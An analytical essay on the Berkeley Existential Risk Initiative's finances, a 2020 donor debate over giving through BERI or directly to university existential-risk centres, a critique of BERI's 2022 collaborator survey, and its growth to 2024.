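BERI finished 2020 with net assets of $2,004,515. Donors had restricted $1,126,796 of this to particular purposes, which left $877,719 that BERI could spend as it liked. A year later, restricted funds had grown to $1.9 million, while unrestricted funds had fallen to $472,118. This fall in unrestricted funds is a good reason for BERI to ask the public for $50,000 even though it held $2 million.

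### Could a small donor add anything?

In December 2020, readers of the EA Forum argued about whether to give to BERI. The argument began in the comments on a long annual review of AI safety organizations, which a pseudonymous donor had written since 2016 to help others decide where to give.

The reviewer liked BERI's strategy. University groups connect existential risk research to mainstream academia, but a donor has little control over how efficiently they work or whether they stay focused on existential risk. Giving through BERI let a donor support academic research while keeping some of that focus. The reviewer's one worry was that BERI was nearly a one-man operation, run by someone the reviewer hardly knew. The reviewer would "probably" donate anyway, but wrote the decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

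BERI's savings did not look excessive either. It had about $2.4 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend about $2.5 million in 2021, so it could last roughly a year without new money. The reviewer became skeptical of a charity's appeals for donations only when it had enough to cover more than about 18 months of spending.

One reader went further and picked BERI as the best choice among the few reviewed organizations that were publicly asking for donations. FHI, CHAI and CSER were not asking. The reader suggested this might be because a direct gift would replace money that the university or another donor would have provided, or would come with limits on how the group could spend it. If so, the reader argued, a donor could increase these groups' resources only by giving to BERI.

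A CSER employee, who disclosed the connection, agreed that BERI was a good choice but replied that all three groups were always open to donations, and posted instructions for giving to each. CHAI's donation page was broken, so anyone giving by credit card had to phone the university's gift office.

The reply corrects the impression that the groups didn't want money, but it doesn't address the main argument, because a group can welcome a gift and still end up with no more to spend.

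SFF's behavior is better evidence. When CHAI announced SFF's gift to BERI, it also reported that SFF had given CHAI $799,000 directly, through the UC Berkeley Foundation. This was more than three times what SFF sent through BERI for the same center. SFF's advisers sat on BERI's board and knew what BERI could do, so they are unlikely to have sent most of the money to the university if they thought direct gifts were useless. The reviewer also planned a significant direct donation to CHAI. The word "only" in the reader's argument was therefore too strong.

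A hypothetical $1,000 gift to CHAI illustrates the remaining disagreement. To find how much extra help CHAI gets, we subtract whatever other donors hold back because of the gift, then multiply the result by the share that CHAI can spend on what it needs in time to matter.

Suppose a donor gives $1,000 directly to CHAI, and other donors give $300 less as a result. If CHAI can use 70% of the remaining $700 in time, the gift buys $490 of extra help. If the donor instead gives through BERI, which can sign a contract this week, CHAI might be able to use 95% of the $700, and the gift would buy $665 of extra help.

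But the 30% may not stay the same. A large funder may also give BERI less after a successful appeal, and BERI could have paid for some trials from the $877,719 it was free to spend. If 50% of a gift to BERI only replaces other money, the gift provides $475 of extra help, slightly less than giving directly would. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The comparison depends mostly on how other donors react, which the reader considered for the universities but not for BERI.

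Donors could restrict a gift to one of BERI's three established collaborators, but this wouldn't have helped much because BERI could then shift general support from that group to another. An unrestricted gift toward new trials probably did more, since $1,000 was 2% of the $50,000 target.

The reader's argument is strongest for a group that has money but can't spend it. When FHI's faculty stopped it from hiring, a direct gift to FHI would have added to its unspent money, while a gift to BERI could have paid somebody to start work. CHAI was in a much better position, and the only case for giving through BERI was that it might be faster.

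### BERI's survey of the people it helped

Papers are a poor way to trace BERI's influence because BERI did not insist that researchers thank it in their acknowledgments. In a January 2022 survey, BERI asked researchers about its influence. It wrote to 58 people, of whom 28 replied, and kept their answers anonymous.

On average, respondents said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more of their own time and effort. That leaves about 11% that would presumably have gone just as well without BERI. Respondents also said that BERI had made 1% of projects slower or more difficult.

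These are very good results for BERI, even though it mostly saved people time rather than enabling work they couldn't have done otherwise. The results also fit BERI's description of its job.

The 1% average is uncertain because only 23 people answered that question. Of those, 22 answered zero and one answered 20%. If the five who skipped it had all answered 20%, the average would have been about 4%, which is still low.

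A more serious problem is that BERI averaged people's percentages without asking how many projects each person had in mind. Suppose one researcher had two projects, both impossible without BERI, and another had 20, of which two were impossible without it. Their answers would average 55%, from 100% and 10%, but only four of the 22 projects, or 18%, would have depended on BERI. The average could instead be too low if the people with the most projects were the most dependent. BERI acknowledged that its simplified results falsely assume each collaborator had the same number of projects.

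BERI also chose whom to survey. It favored people it had helped recently and added some who had worked closely with it before 2021. People who had tried BERI once and lost interest were less likely to get the survey. Just over half of the recipients never replied, and satisfied people may have been more likely to answer. In the most pessimistic case, everyone who didn't reply would have said that none of their projects depended on BERI, and the 35% would fall to about 17%. The true figure is probably between the two.

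The respondents were also judging an organization that gave them free help, and many presumably wanted more. Anonymity makes flattery less likely, but it doesn't make people good at estimating what would have happened without the help. A researcher who remembers a frustrating week with the purchasing office may be too quick to conclude that the project would have failed.

One person commented that they doubted they could have set up an organization without BERI. Another's only complaint was that "There isn't more of it". A third found BERI's advice generally good, but thought they would sometimes have done better to follow their own intuition. After leaving a research organization, a fourth no longer qualified for BERI's help and had to move operations elsewhere.

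Even a perfect version of this survey would leave out part of what a donor wants to know. A project that would not have happened without BERI may not have been worth doing, and BERI did not ask about the quality of the projects. The researcher's time and the donor's money would otherwise have gone to something else. BERI also weighted its sample toward people it had helped in 2021, so the answers describe 2020 only indirectly.

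The survey is fairly strong evidence that BERI did some good. Nearly half of the people contacted answered, and they reported large benefits and almost no harm. The survey is much weaker evidence that BERI was a better use of money than another charity.

### Growth after 2020

BERI planned to spend around $2.5 million in 2021 and spent $2,449,349, about 2% less. It also intended to take on more trial groups. It opened another round of applications on 29 April 2021, and had 14 collaborations by January 2022, compared with nine in the summer of 2020.

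A $60,000 grant had helped turn BERI's trial with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) into a main collaboration, and much larger grants soon followed. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* lists $333,000 from Tallinn in SFF's first funding round of 2021. Open Philanthropy then gave BERI $210,000 for stipends in SERI's summer research fellowship, and in June 2022 it gave $400,000 for that year's program, which matched students with mentors.

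Much of this money was for the students, so the amount is a poor measure of how much work BERI did. But Open Philanthropy had supported SERI separately in January 2021 and still chose to send the fellowship money through BERI. It had a choice of routes and seems to have found this one useful, and that choice is less likely to be mere politeness than a survey answer is.

BERI's income and spending, in millions of dollars, changed as follows, according to Siviq:

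| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 0.86 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| 2020 | 1.95 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| 2021 | 2.80 | 2.45 | 2.37 |
| 2022 | 6.86 | 3.43 | 5.80 |
| 2023 | 7.27 | 6.95 | 6.12 |
| 2024 | 5.76 | 7.57 | 4.31 |

BERI's total spending fell until 2021, even though its collaborations were growing. Spending on everything except grants rose from about $1.25 million in 2020 to $1.84 million in 2021, while grants fell by almost $1 million. From 2022, the new work was large enough to raise total spending too. BERI opened another call for trial collaborators in July 2023, and by January 2024 it was working with 37 university groups.

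In April 2026 BERI's homepage gave a total of more than 150 "groups and projects supported". This can't be compared directly with the 37. It appears to count everyone BERI has ever supported, and it includes projects outside universities for which BERI is the fiscal sponsor, providing the legal and financial home they would otherwise have to create themselves. The same page also gave totals of "over 115" and "over 105", probably because nobody had updated the older text.

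BERI also claimed on its homepage that it had spent more than $33 million on programs since 2017. That is plausible, because its tax filings show about $31 million in total spending by the end of 2024. But the $33 million includes grants from before BERI stopped making them, so it too overstates the free help university researchers received.
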